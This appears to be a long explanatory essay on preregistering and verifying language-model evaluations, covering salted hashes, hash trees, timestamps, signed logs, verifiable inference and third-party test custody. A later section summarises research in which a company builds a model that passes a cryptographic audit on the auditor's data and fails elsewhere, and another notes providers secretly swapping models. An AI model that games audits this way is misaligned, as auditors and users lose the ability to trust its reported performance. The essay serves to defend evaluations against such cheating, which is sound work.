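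Software that rebuilds a plan from its contents must always produce the same canonical form, with the fields in the same order and every number written the same way. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML* reports that each of the four versions of falsify, written in different programming languages, exposed a different problem in the specification. An evaluator with a single plan can avoid these problems by keeping the original file unchanged and publishing an exact copy. Corrections can go in a new file with its own hash and date, as they did in *Don't Pick a Winner*.

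### Why a short question needs a salt

Suppose the evaluator hashes each dose question separately, and one reads, "A patient weighs 18 kg. The prescribed amount is 15 mg/kg. What is the dose?" An outsider who has seen the wording in a published example only has to guess the two numbers. With 100 possible weights and 100 possible amounts, there are 10,000 candidates. A laptop can hash them all in well under a second and find the one that matches.

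A 32-byte salt stops this because the outsider would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The evaluator must generate it randomly and keep it secret until the reveal. Hashing all 50 questions in one file also makes guessing much harder, since an outsider would have to get the whole file right at once, but adding a salt takes almost no effort and removes the need to judge how guessable a file is.

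*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes hashing with a public salt for another purpose, which is to let anyone test a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects without publishing an answer key. Experts would write the questions and hash the answers, and an auditor would publish the questions with those hashes. Because the salt is public, a developer could then hash a model's answer and check for a match. The scheme doesn't help an evaluator who wants to keep prompts secret, because it publishes the questions.

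Bricman uses each question as the salt for its answer. This prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashed answers and using it on every question, but the attacker can still guess the answer to a particular question. He therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that make each guess take about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would take a week, but a yes-or-no question would take at most two minutes. His scheme also needs answers with only one correct spelling, since a difference of a few characters gives a completely different hash.

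An evaluator committing to prompts doesn't need a slow hash function, because nobody has to check anything before the reveal and the salt can stay secret until then.

### Revealing some questions and keeping others

An evaluator who wants to show readers a few questions after the run and save the rest for another model can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A single hash of the whole file doesn't allow this, because checking it requires the whole file.

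With four questions, the evaluator gives each question its own salt and computes the hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. The next step is to hash them in pairs, and then hash the two results together:

h₁₂ = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = SHA-256(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = SHA-256(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The evaluator publishes and dates only the root. To reveal question 3 later, they publish its text and salt along with h₄ and h₁₂. The reader computes h₃ from the text and salt, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, question 3 was in the original set. The reader has seen only hashes of the other questions, and because each question has its own secret salt, the reader can't test guesses at their text against those hashes.

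The number of extra hashes needed to reveal one question grows slowly, from about six for a set of 50 questions to about eleven for a set of 1,200. For a small evaluation, a plain list of 50 salted hashes works as well and is easier to explain. The evaluator can hash the list and have that hash timestamped.

An evaluator who reveals only some of the questions can mislead readers by showing the ten best and hiding forty poor ones. Letting someone else choose which to reveal is safer, as is choosing with a random number that becomes public after the run. The plan should also state the total number of questions, so that readers know how many remain hidden. The falsify developer lists this kind of protection as planned for a later version.

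### Who sets the date

A hash contains no date. Evaluators have several ways to attach one, and they differ mainly in who controls the clock.

| Method | Who sets the date | What the public can see before the reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry with an embargo | The registry | Often nothing | The registry holds the secret text |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | A timestamp authority | Nothing, unless the evaluator publishes it | An evaluator can collect many and show one |
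| Transparency log | The log's operator or a separate timestamp authority | The entry, but not the plan | Readers may not know whose entry it is |
| Git commit | The evaluator's own computer | Nothing, if the repository is private | The evaluator can choose the date |

A registry is the easiest option for an evaluator without technical help. Thomas and colleagues filed their plan on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, before the models they intended to test were released, and anyone can now read it. Some registries let researchers keep a plan private for a time. An evaluator who doesn't want the registry to hold the questions can register a salted hash of them alongside a public description of the study.

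*RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out an internet standard for timestamps. The evaluator sends a hash of the file to a timestamp authority, which returns a token containing the hash and the time, signed with a key reserved for that purpose. The authority never sees the file. Under the standard, the token must not name the requester, so evaluators should put their own names in the file before hashing it.

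The reader has to trust the authority's clock and its key. If someone steals the key, they can produce backdated tokens, and readers can no longer trust any token signed with it. As one protection, Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities. They also recommend timestamping old tokens again before their signatures become too weak, which matters if a regulator might check an evaluation ten years later.

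A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but can't rewrite without being detected. Software publishers use such logs to expose fake releases. According to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), these logs use hash trees, and nobody can hide, delete or modify an entry once it is added. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor, which can provide proof that it contains an entry.

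Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the new version of the Rekor log no longer returns signed timestamps and that users should get them from a separate timestamp authority. The new version also drops the search index, which makes it harder for readers to look for other plans from the same evaluator. An evaluator who uses Rekor should therefore also get an RFC 3161 token, and publish the details of both the log entry and the token.

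Many researchers use git, the standard program for recording changes to code. Each saved version, or commit, includes the hash of the one before it, so altering an old version changes the hash of every later one. But the date comes from the author's computer, so the author can set it to anything, and can even rebuild the whole history with false dates. Uploading the commit to a public site helps if the site keeps its own record of when the upload arrived.

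Several recent studies acknowledge this weakness. *LuthorSQL* gives times for each registration and result but says they are "our own records rather than an external timestamp". For one test, the researchers first saved the registration and the result together, at 21:45, so even their own records can't show which came first. They plan to use an external registry in future. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, the researchers froze one plan at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but that time appears only in their private repository. They published the plan's hash after the results were known, so readers can use it to detect only changes made after publication.

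Git records can also point to the wrong version of a file. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, marked three registrations with git tags, which are labels for particular saved versions. He later found that for two of them, his list of registrations gave an earlier version than the tag, so a reader who followed the list would have opened the wrong one. Publishing the hash of the plan itself would have made the mistake easy to spot.

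*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) offers a partial defence of private records. Its run logs record the code version that produced them, so faking the order of the plan and the runs would mean inventing hours of model output as well as changing a date. An outside timestamp is easy to get, though, and would save readers from having to judge how hard the fraud would be.

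### A hash covers only what is in the file

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is the format that falsify uses. Its developer, Cüneyt Öztürk, is the Manifund applicant whose survey of Singapore's case studies appeared earlier. A PRML file has nine required fields: the format version, an identifier, the creation time, the metric, a comparison such as "at least", the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the random seed, and the producer. The software puts these fields into canonical form and computes their SHA-256 hash. A public registry can add an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Rekor entry. The file becomes public by default, but a sealed option publishes only the hash and timestamps.

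The software's receipt confirms only that the file existed no later than a certain time, and it includes a warning that this does not show that the run happened afterwards. The summary in the developer's Manifund application, "It proves the bar was locked first", overstates this guarantee.

PRML's required fields don't include the prompt, the model or the scorer, although it has optional fields for the model and the code. An evaluator can still commit to exact prompts by putting every complete prompt in the dataset file, whose hash then covers them.

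It is important to check what that hash refers to. *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, by the developer writing as sk8ordie84, gives a sample file for a well-known set of images. The file's dataset hash begins e3b0c442 and is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but an evaluator who copied it could get a valid timestamp for a plan that fixed no data.

Nearly everything known about PRML comes from its developer, who works alone and wrote all four versions of the software. In September 2026 the developer was seeking $6,000 for a first outside review, according to Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*. The reviewer would check, among other things, the binding property, which means that a sealed commitment cannot be opened as a different set of criteria. The developer has used the tool on at least one real evaluation, a test of a text watermark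 with six pass marks fixed on 11 October 2026, and published all 12 outcomes, including the four that missed their marks.

A larger evaluation may need several hashes. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that hospital physicists make, such as the radiation dose that a treatment machine delivers. Programs generate the questions by filling in numbers, and a secret 32-byte key determines which numbers appear in the test. Nusrat published one hash that fixes only the parameters of all 1,200 test items. The wording of the questions and the program that marks the answers are in the software package, which has its own hash.

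A reader checking a test question would therefore need the parameters and the right version of the package, because Nusrat lists separate hashes for versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1. Neither kind of hash would reveal a change in a run's temperature, because that setting is not part of the test questions or the marking program.

The hashes also lock in mistakes. After the runs, Nusrat found that, on two points, some questions about radiation shielding misstated the governing report or left something unspecified. Four answers from the best models were marked wrong even though they followed the report. Nusrat kept the original marking, disclosed the problem and left the correction for the next version.

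### Many plans, no reveal, and leaked questions

Commitments take almost no effort to make, so an evaluator can make many and reveal only one. With twelve possible prompts, the evaluator could timestamp a plan for each, run them all, and reveal only the plan that scored best. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, so someone who commits to all of them is certain to have a perfect forecast with a genuine timestamp. The documentation for falsify says that its format doesn't solve this problem.

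An evaluator could timestamp several plans and reveal only the one that suits the results. Salted hashes make this harder to detect because the unopened plans look like random text, and RFC 3161 tokens leave no public trace unless the evaluator publishes them. A good defence is to announce the hash before the run where the intended readers will see it, such as on the evaluator's website, or to send it to the model's developer. Readers could then question why one evaluation had twelve announcements. Evaluators can also number their commitments and promise to open every one. Someone could still use a second identity, but they would lose the easiest way to hide a failed plan.

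The second failure is never revealing the plan. An evaluator who dislikes the result can keep the file private, and a hash alone doesn't tell readers what the study was about. Evaluators can avoid suspicion by publishing a short description and a reveal date with the hash. They can also give the file and salt to a third party to release on that date. The third party's copy protects against accidental loss too, since nobody can check the plan against the hash without the exact file and salt.

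Nusrat keeps the MedPhysBench test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the commitment. If the questions leak, a new key will generate a fresh set. Publishing the old key then would do little harm and would let anyone confirm that the hash was genuine.

The third failure comes from publishing the models' answers too early. Bahuguna tested small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions whose creators restrict access to keep them out of training data. To protect the questions, he stored only a hash of each prompt. Before releasing the answers, he scanned them for short sequences of words from the questions and got 5,669 hits across 198 files, because the models had restated the questions while working through them.

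Bahuguna released data without the question text and put the full answers behind an access request. An evaluator with secret prompts should do something similar until the reveal, for example by publishing only scores and final letters. A scan for copied wording is still worth running, although it can miss a paraphrase. Prompts are never completely secret when a model is tested through its provider, because the provider receives every question.

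### What a matching hash proves

Suppose the dose evaluator publishes the plan after the run. A reader recomputes its hash, finds that all 64 characters match the commitment, and confirms that a timestamp authority dated the commitment 14:05 UTC on 8 January 2027. The hash must have existed by then, and so must the file, since nobody knows how to write a file to fit an existing hash. This assumes that SHA-256 remains secure, that the authority's clock was accurate, and that its signing key had not been compromised.

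A matching hash doesn't identify who wrote the plan or rule out other plans. It also doesn't show that the run came later and followed the plan, or that the questions measure what the evaluator says they do. The reported score needs separate evidence too. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, have evaluators commit to their reports before revealing them, and note that consistent commitments do not establish that a reported score equals the one the run produced.

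The reader can therefore conclude exactly this:

> This exact file existed by 14:05 UTC on 8 January 2027, and so did every file whose hash it contains.

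## Showing that the answers came after the plan and from the planned run

A timestamp shows that the dose plan existed by 8 January 2027, but not whether the evaluator had already seen answers. Medley 3 is already on the market, so the evaluator could have tried twelve prompts on the 50 questions on 7 January, registered the best one the next day, and run it again on the 11th. The plan, hash, timestamp and final answers would all be genuine, but the score would come from the best of twelve prompts.

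The evaluator can also cheat after registering, for example by running the registered prompt five times and publishing only the best run, or by sending some requests to a different model. A reader needs evidence from outside the plan to rule out any of this.

### Searching first and registering afterwards

Running the chosen prompt again wouldn't reveal the search, because most of the prompt's advantage is real. Suppose, as before, that scores from different reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of five points, and that randomness in the model's answers adds an error of about two points to each score. The best of twelve scores will on average be nearly nine points above that of a typical wording. Just over one of those points comes from lucky answers and would disappear on the rerun, but the other seven or eight come from the wording and would remain.

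Vaccaro raises this objection to her own proposal. As a partial remedy, her template requires researchers to disclose their pilot history, including whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. A good prompt often takes several attempts, so she doesn't treat a long history as misconduct. But a reader who knows that the registered prompt was the best of fifteen can expect its score to be somewhat inflated.

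The disclosure is most useful if it also says which questions the evaluator used and how they picked the winning prompt. A reader should worry about a pilot that tried twelve prompts on the test questions and kept the best, but much less about one that tried six prompts on 20 other questions and kept the prompt that produced the fewest unreadable answers.

All this relies on honesty. "Dishonest researchers can always lie," Vaccaro writes, though she argues that registration makes lying riskier, especially when researchers also share their raw outputs and code. Her argument is plausible for a large team, where several people know what happened, but weaker for one person with an account at a model provider. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder but argues that it leaves researchers' incentives unchanged.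 Registering doesn't remove an evaluator's need for an impressive score, and searching for one privately costs a few dollars.

Readers can rely less on the evaluator's word if the evaluator didn't have access at registration to something needed to produce the answers, such as the model or the questions.

### Registering for a model nobody can query yet

Thomas and colleagues propose using a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers develop their prompts on current models, then register the whole procedure along with a rule for which future models qualify. They then run the registered analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration.

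To test the idea, they posed as a researcher looking for effects that don't exist. They used the peer-review and food-diary tasks described earlier, with 100 items in each. The correct share of "AI" answers is 0% for the reviews, and the second day of a diary should be lower in calories about 50% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under 11 configurations. Some changed only the temperature, top-p or number of items per prompt. Others pushed towards the desired answer, for example by describing the diet programme as promising or by asking the model to consider evidence that the second day was lower. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if at least 3% of the valid answers were "AI", or at least 53% were "Day 2". Then they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

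| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of these results come from looking back at models that were already available. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20.

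Their registration didn't list GPT 5.4, which had come out on 5 March, among the pilot models. They added it to the analysis later "for completeness". They disclose this and say that it doesn't bear on the confirmatory analysis, but all seven hacks in the "six out of seven" come from that model. Using it doesn't seem to have made the result look better, since the protocol would have blocked five hacks out of five with the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat. Both samples are tiny, and the 95% interval for six out of seven runs from 49% to 97%.

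A cunning researcher would choose carefully among successful configurations, so Thomas and colleagues tried registering the one with the highest score on the latest model, and the one that had hacked the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. When they restricted the eligible models to a single company, it blocked at least half, although some of those groups were very small.

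They also checked whether real effects can still be detected under the protocol, since a protocol that blocked every finding would be useless. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in a set share of pairs, from 55% to 95% in steps of 5 points. When one model detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a fresh resample. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlapped at every strength of effect, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rates are equal.

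For a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for the next model would have been 10.3 days and the mean 14.5 days. Both figures assume the researcher would accept a model from any of the four companies.

### How much of the protection is noise

The 53% bar is low for a test with 100 items. A model that guessed independently on every pair would reach it about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 "hacks" could therefore be luck, which we wouldn't expect to carry over to the next model.

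In the food-diary task, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the bar, and 12 of those 44 hacks (27%) carried over to the next model. A configuration that had worked on one model was therefore barely more likely than average to work on the next. If results on successive models were unrelated, the protocol would have blocked about 76% of hacks, slightly more than the 73% it did block.

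Thomas and colleagues repeated their analysis with other bars and found that the protection held unless the bar was very low. The table covers four of these bars for the food diaries, with counts based on their published results.

| Bar for a hack | Chance of reaching it by guessing | Results that reached it | Hacks that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46% | 90 of 184 (49%) | 51 of 86 (59%) |
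| 53% | 31% | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| 55% | 18% | 19 of 184 (10%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| 59% | 4% | 2 of 184 (1%) | 0 of 2 |

As the threshold rises, the protocol appears to block more hacks, but mostly because fewer results of any kind reach the threshold. Thomas and colleagues note that an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two results reached 59%, fewer than guessing would produce, so by the usual standard there was hardly any p-hacking to block in this task.

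The high bars are rarer than would be expected from guessing because the models weren't guessing. They all judged the same 100 pairs, and the second day was lower in 49 of them, so a perfect model would score 49% every time.

The study includes an accidental test of luck in a single run, which differs from luck in the choice of pairs. Two configurations used the same plain prompt at temperature zero and differed only in top-p, which should make no difference at that temperature. Five models reached 53% with the first configuration, and four of the five did so again with the second. So a hack often recurs when the same model is rerun on the same pairs, and changing the model seems to break some hacks that a rerun would not. But the protocol blocked all five hacks from the first configuration and only two of seven from the second, so the result for any one configuration is very weak evidence.

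The researchers would have had to retest the hacks on the same model with new pairs to separate the effect of a new model from chance in the original 100 pairs. They made this comparison for real effects in the power check but didn't report it for hacks.

In the peer-review task, more of the carry-over looks real. Only 23 of 197 results (12%) reached the 3% bar, but 6 of those 23 hacks (26%) carried over. Some configurations seem to bias several models in the same direction. For example, when the prompt contained ten reviews instead of one, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all reached the bar, one after another. The bar is low here too, because 3% is three reviews, and 10 of the 23 hacks had exactly three.

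The figure of about 73% is therefore poor evidence that hacks are specific to one model. The same data provide a better argument for the protocol. A researcher who was free to search all 11 configurations could have found a hack in the food-diary task on 15 of the 18 models with usable results. One who had to commit to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have succeeded 27% of the time. In the peer-review task, the figures are 12 of 19 models and 26%. The protocol helps by limiting the researcher to one attempt instead of eleven, and using an unreleased model lets readers believe that the limit was kept.

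Waiting for a new model also isn't enough without a registration. Four of the six models that came out after Thomas and colleagues registered still had at least one configuration that worked, so a researcher who waited and then searched would usually have found one.

A researcher could still make all eleven attempts by registering each configuration separately and showing readers only the one that worked. Some registries make this harder. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, AsPredicted flags plans that are too similar and links similar plans filed within days of each other, so that a reader of one can find the rest. These checks don't help if the researcher spreads the plans over several registries or keeps them as private hashes.

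The protocol also assumes that the researcher had no early access to the model. A model released six days after registration almost certainly already existed inside the company when the plan was registered, and outside testers may have been using it for weeks.

Thomas and colleagues designed their protocol for researchers who use a model as a tool, to label reviews or diaries, and who can accept whichever suitable model comes next. An evaluator who has to report on Medley 3 can't substitute another model. The idea still works when a developer invites outsiders to test a model before release. If the evaluators register their plans before they get access, the developer can confirm the date their accounts began to work. An evaluator of released products could do something similar by registering a plan now for testing the next version of Medley.

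### What a log of the run can show

A complete log is the best evidence that the run followed the plan. For the dose evaluation, it would contain the full text of all 200 requests, each with its settings, the model name the provider returned, the time, the raw answer, and any failed attempts. A reader could compare each prompt with the registered file, check that every question appears four times, and run the registered scoring program on the raw answers. These checks would reveal swapped examples or missing refusals. Vaccaro recommends keeping such logs for commercial models in particular.

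But the evaluator produces the log and could edit it. *Proposal for cryptographic method to rigorously verify LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests signing each prompt and answer as the conversation happens. Each signature also covers the one before it, so nobody can later alter or remove a message in the middle without breaking the chain of signatures. The author had seen a video in which someone confused a chatbot by rewriting its earlier replies, and wanted readers to be able to detect such edits.

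The value of a signature depends on who holds the key. An evaluator who holds it can invent an answer and sign it. If the provider signed each answer together with the prompt, the time and the model name, readers would know that the provider returned the answer.

Even a signed chain doesn't show whether other chains exist. An evaluator who ran the evaluation five times has five complete logs and can publish just one. The provider's billing records would help readers detect extra runs. The planned run takes 200 requests, and an earlier search through twelve prompts, with four repeats of each question, would have added 2,400. If the evaluator published an account statement for the weeks around the run, a reader who saw 2,600 requests instead of 200 would have good reason to ask about the rest. But an evaluator could hide the extra requests by using a second account, and there are no billing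 records when an open-weight model runs on the evaluator's own computer.

### Proving which model answered

The log records the model's name as the provider reports it. Wang (2025) points out that in networks where anyone can offer to run models for others, a provider can save money by secretly running a compressed version. Verifiable inference methods let a customer check for this. They would detect a change to the model behind the same name, which is one of the gaps the exact dose plan left open.

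The strongest methods use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that the best of these methods are still thousands of times slower than running the model without a proof.

Pal and colleagues offer a check that needs less computation, for customers who already encrypt their prompts. The customer hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the rest of it. The provider runs the model on the encrypted text and returns the model's raw scores for every position. The customer compares the scores at the three hidden positions with a table that a trusted party made earlier by running the genuine model. In tests on small Llama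 and Qwen models, ordinary variation between runs of the same model moved the scores at most 10.9 from the expected values. The smallest distance for an altered model was 471, after a single step of further training, so a substitution is easy to spot.

The method assumes that the model's weights are public, which rules out most commercial models. A provider that skips part of the calculation may also escape detection. If it leaves out one random token of a 100-token prompt, for example, it will still pass about 97% of the time, although it saves very little computation. The dose plan also sets the temperature to 0.7, and at any temperature above zero the provider can claim to have drawn any token that had some chance of appearing. Pal and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof for the sampling step alone, which would take little computation because the step is so small.

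Even a perfect proof for every published answer wouldn't stop an evaluator from leaving other answers out. Each proof would show only that the named model gave that answer to that prompt.

Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a company uses such proofs to show that its secret model is accurate or fair on an auditor's dataset. They found that if the company sees the dataset before it commits to a model, it can build one that does well on that dataset and badly elsewhere. In one demonstration, a model passed the audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The cryptographic proof was valid, but it covered only the auditor's examples.

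Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six papers don't describe the audit in enough detail to be sure, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make their schemes vulnerable. Luck and colleagues recommend testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the company should commit to its model before it can learn the test data, and auditors should draw fresh data for later audits.

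In a preregistered evaluation, the evaluator should fix the questions before seeing any answers, and the developer should fix the model before seeing the questions. An evaluator who publishes every prompt in December and tests a model that its developer finishes in January meets the first condition but breaks the second. Publishing only a salted hash of the prompts avoids this problem for the first run, but once the provider has received the questions, its next model may no longer be independent of them.

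### Letting someone else hold the questions

An evaluator can't search for a prompt that suits particular questions without having the questions. Several proposals therefore give them to an outside party.

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, suggest an occasional exam for language models, modelled on the international olympiads for school students. The organisers publish the rules in advance, including the length and time limits and the scoring method. They keep the questions and task types secret, but publish a hash of the encrypted question file. Developers submit their models before anyone outside a small committee sees a question. The organisers run every model with the same software, then release the questions and the code.

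This would prevent a kind of selection that a developer's own plan can't. Cruz and Aji cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing one. In the Olympiad, a developer would have to choose a version before seeing the exam.

The organisers would still have to write the instructions and decide how to handle failed requests. Cruz and Aji want them to preregister these decisions and to rerun every model if they have to fix a bug. They also suggest repeating some questions to detect a model that changes during the exam. They would still report commercial models separately and treat those results as less certain, because the provider could switch models or add tools without the organisers knowing. The organisers can run open-weight models on their own machines.

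The Olympiad is still a proposal. It depends on organisers who keep secrets and are impartial, and on people willing to write good questions for an event with no track record. A small set of tasks could also favour one model by accident.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, address the narrower problem that a judge may score an answer differently when told who wrote it. In their system, a judge model scores an anonymous answer and publishes a salted hash of the score on a blockchain, a shared public record. The system then reveals which model wrote the answer, and the judge reveals the score and the salt. A score raised after the model was named would not match the published hash.

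Their evidence for hiding writers' names from judges is thin. Seven models marked answers to 58 questions, with and without the writers' names. Three of the seven had written the answers, though none marked its own. Some of the shifts are striking. For example, one judge gave answers about the computer-chip dispute 7 more points when Sarvam M was named as their writer. But there were many comparisons. Each table has 18 pairings of judge and author, so chance alone would make about one significant at the 5% level. The table for all factual questions has one significant pairing, and the table for subjective questions has two.

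The system also requires readers to trust whoever operates the judge. The operator could show the judge the models' names before it scores the answer, and the hashes would still match. The judge might even recognise a model by its style. Pardasani and Singh ran their demonstration on Anvil, which developers use to simulate a blockchain, so it didn't yet give outsiders an independent record.

The US government has gone further. In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Organisations supply an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral third party. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of testing. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests have 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on variants in the human genome,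 and 3,000 on recognising public emergencies in images. At launch, the list of models contained a single example.

AITE keeps the people who want a good score away from both the questions and the scoring. NIST also says it posts results for every submitted system, with the organisation's name. If it keeps to that, a developer can't submit ten versions and let the public see only one. Readers still have to trust NIST's software and security, and trust each data provider not to share its questions with a developer. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that with so few datasets, people shouldn't expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

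A small evaluator can use this arrangement without a national laboratory. The dose evaluator could register the system message, the template and the scoring program, then ask a pharmacist at the hospital to draw 50 prescriptions at random and keep them private. On the day of the run, the pharmacist's computer fills in the template, sends the requests and saves the log. The evaluator can pilot any number of wordings on other questions beforehand, but can't choose one for how well it works on those 50. The evaluator also can't discard a disappointing run without the pharmacist knowing. Readers would still have to trust the pharmacist, who has no stake in the score.

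## Why a fixed question can still measure the wrong thing

Suppose the evaluator registers every file before running the dose evaluation, an outside pharmacist holds the questions, and the log matches the plan. Medley 3 scores 74%, and nobody has reason to doubt the number. The score may still be poor evidence that the model can calculate doses, because none of these precautions improves the questions.

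### From a score to a claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that people often confuse. A measurement is a value, such as 15 correct answers to 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An evaluation is an interpretation of that value in context, such as that the system is good at competition algebra. A claim is a further assertion based on the evaluation, perhaps that the system reasons about mathematics as well as people do. The same evidence can be good enough for one claim and far too weak for another, so Salaudeen and colleagues judge each claim against its evidence instead of declaring a whole test valid or invalid.

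The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. The framework distinguishes claims about directly measurable things from claims about abstract abilities, such as reasoning. It applies to the dose evaluation as follows.

| Claim based on the 74% | What the evaluator also has to show |
|---|---|
| Medley 3 gets about three in four multiple-choice dose questions right | The questions cover the range of such questions, and the result holds wherever the claim is meant to apply |
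| Medley 3 would do about as well working from patients' charts | Scores on the test predict scores on charts |
| Medley 3 reasons well about medicine | The test captures the main parts of medical reasoning, and doesn't mostly measure something else, such as memory |

Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA, a set of hard science questions that one developer has presented as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which supports a claim about answering specialised multiple-choice questions. There is much less evidence for the claim about general reasoning. The paper that introduced GPQA did not compare scores with other tests of reasoning, and a model might do well by remembering a lot of science.

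Registering the exact prompts addresses one alternative explanation for a score, that the evaluator changed the wording after seeing the registered run's answers, but leaves at least six others.

| Other explanation | How it could arise in the dose evaluation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | Every question uses round numbers and a single drug | Ask pharmacists which calculations they do, and count the questions on each |
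| Answer format | Three of the four options are absurd doses | Ask for a number, with no options |
| Training on the questions | The evaluator took them from a published textbook | Write new questions of the same kind |
| Scorer error | The registered program accepts only a bare letter, so it marks "Answer: B" wrong | Have people mark a sample of answers |
| Recognising a test | The model takes more care over a tidy exam question than over a nurse's hurried message | Put the same cases into realistic messages |
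| Weak transfer to real use | A real chart buries the patient's weight among other numbers | Test the model on charts |

Asking every model the same fixed questions doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which discusses attacks on AI systems, points out that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if the registered scoring program accepts "B" but not "Answer: B", it measures dose calculation in a model that writes "B" but compliance with formatting in a model that writes "Answer: B".

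Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran into this problem while testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. On four benchmarks that required a free-form answer to match a label exactly, their model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from HELM, an earlier large study, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. This is probably because HELM's prompts included solved examples, which show a model what format to use, and theirs did not. The correlations are rough because only three models appeared in both studies, but Desai and colleagues still dropped the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

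### What benchmark builders check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers address these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each paper's definition of its subject, choice of tasks, scoring method and justification for its claims.

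Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks came from whatever datasets were easy to get, as did some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

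These figures describe what the papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if no paper argues that it is. The coding also involved judgement. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers and agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the phenomenon, separate it from unrelated skills, choose representative items, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for models having trained on the items, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. None of these eight recommendations is preregistration, and a registered evaluation could ignore them all. The best time to work through the list is before registering, because after that any change to the items or the scorer is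 a deviation.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows whether the test items cover the ability in the claim. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. The setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. Preregistering the exact wording of every AIME question wouldn't fix this.

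Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same thing. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, then checked whether the benchmarks in each group ranked models similarly. The rankings mostly agreed for tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, but often did not for tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, where many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues allow that two bias tests may each measure a real kind of bias, but if the tests rank models in unrelated orders, neither can support a claim about bias in general.

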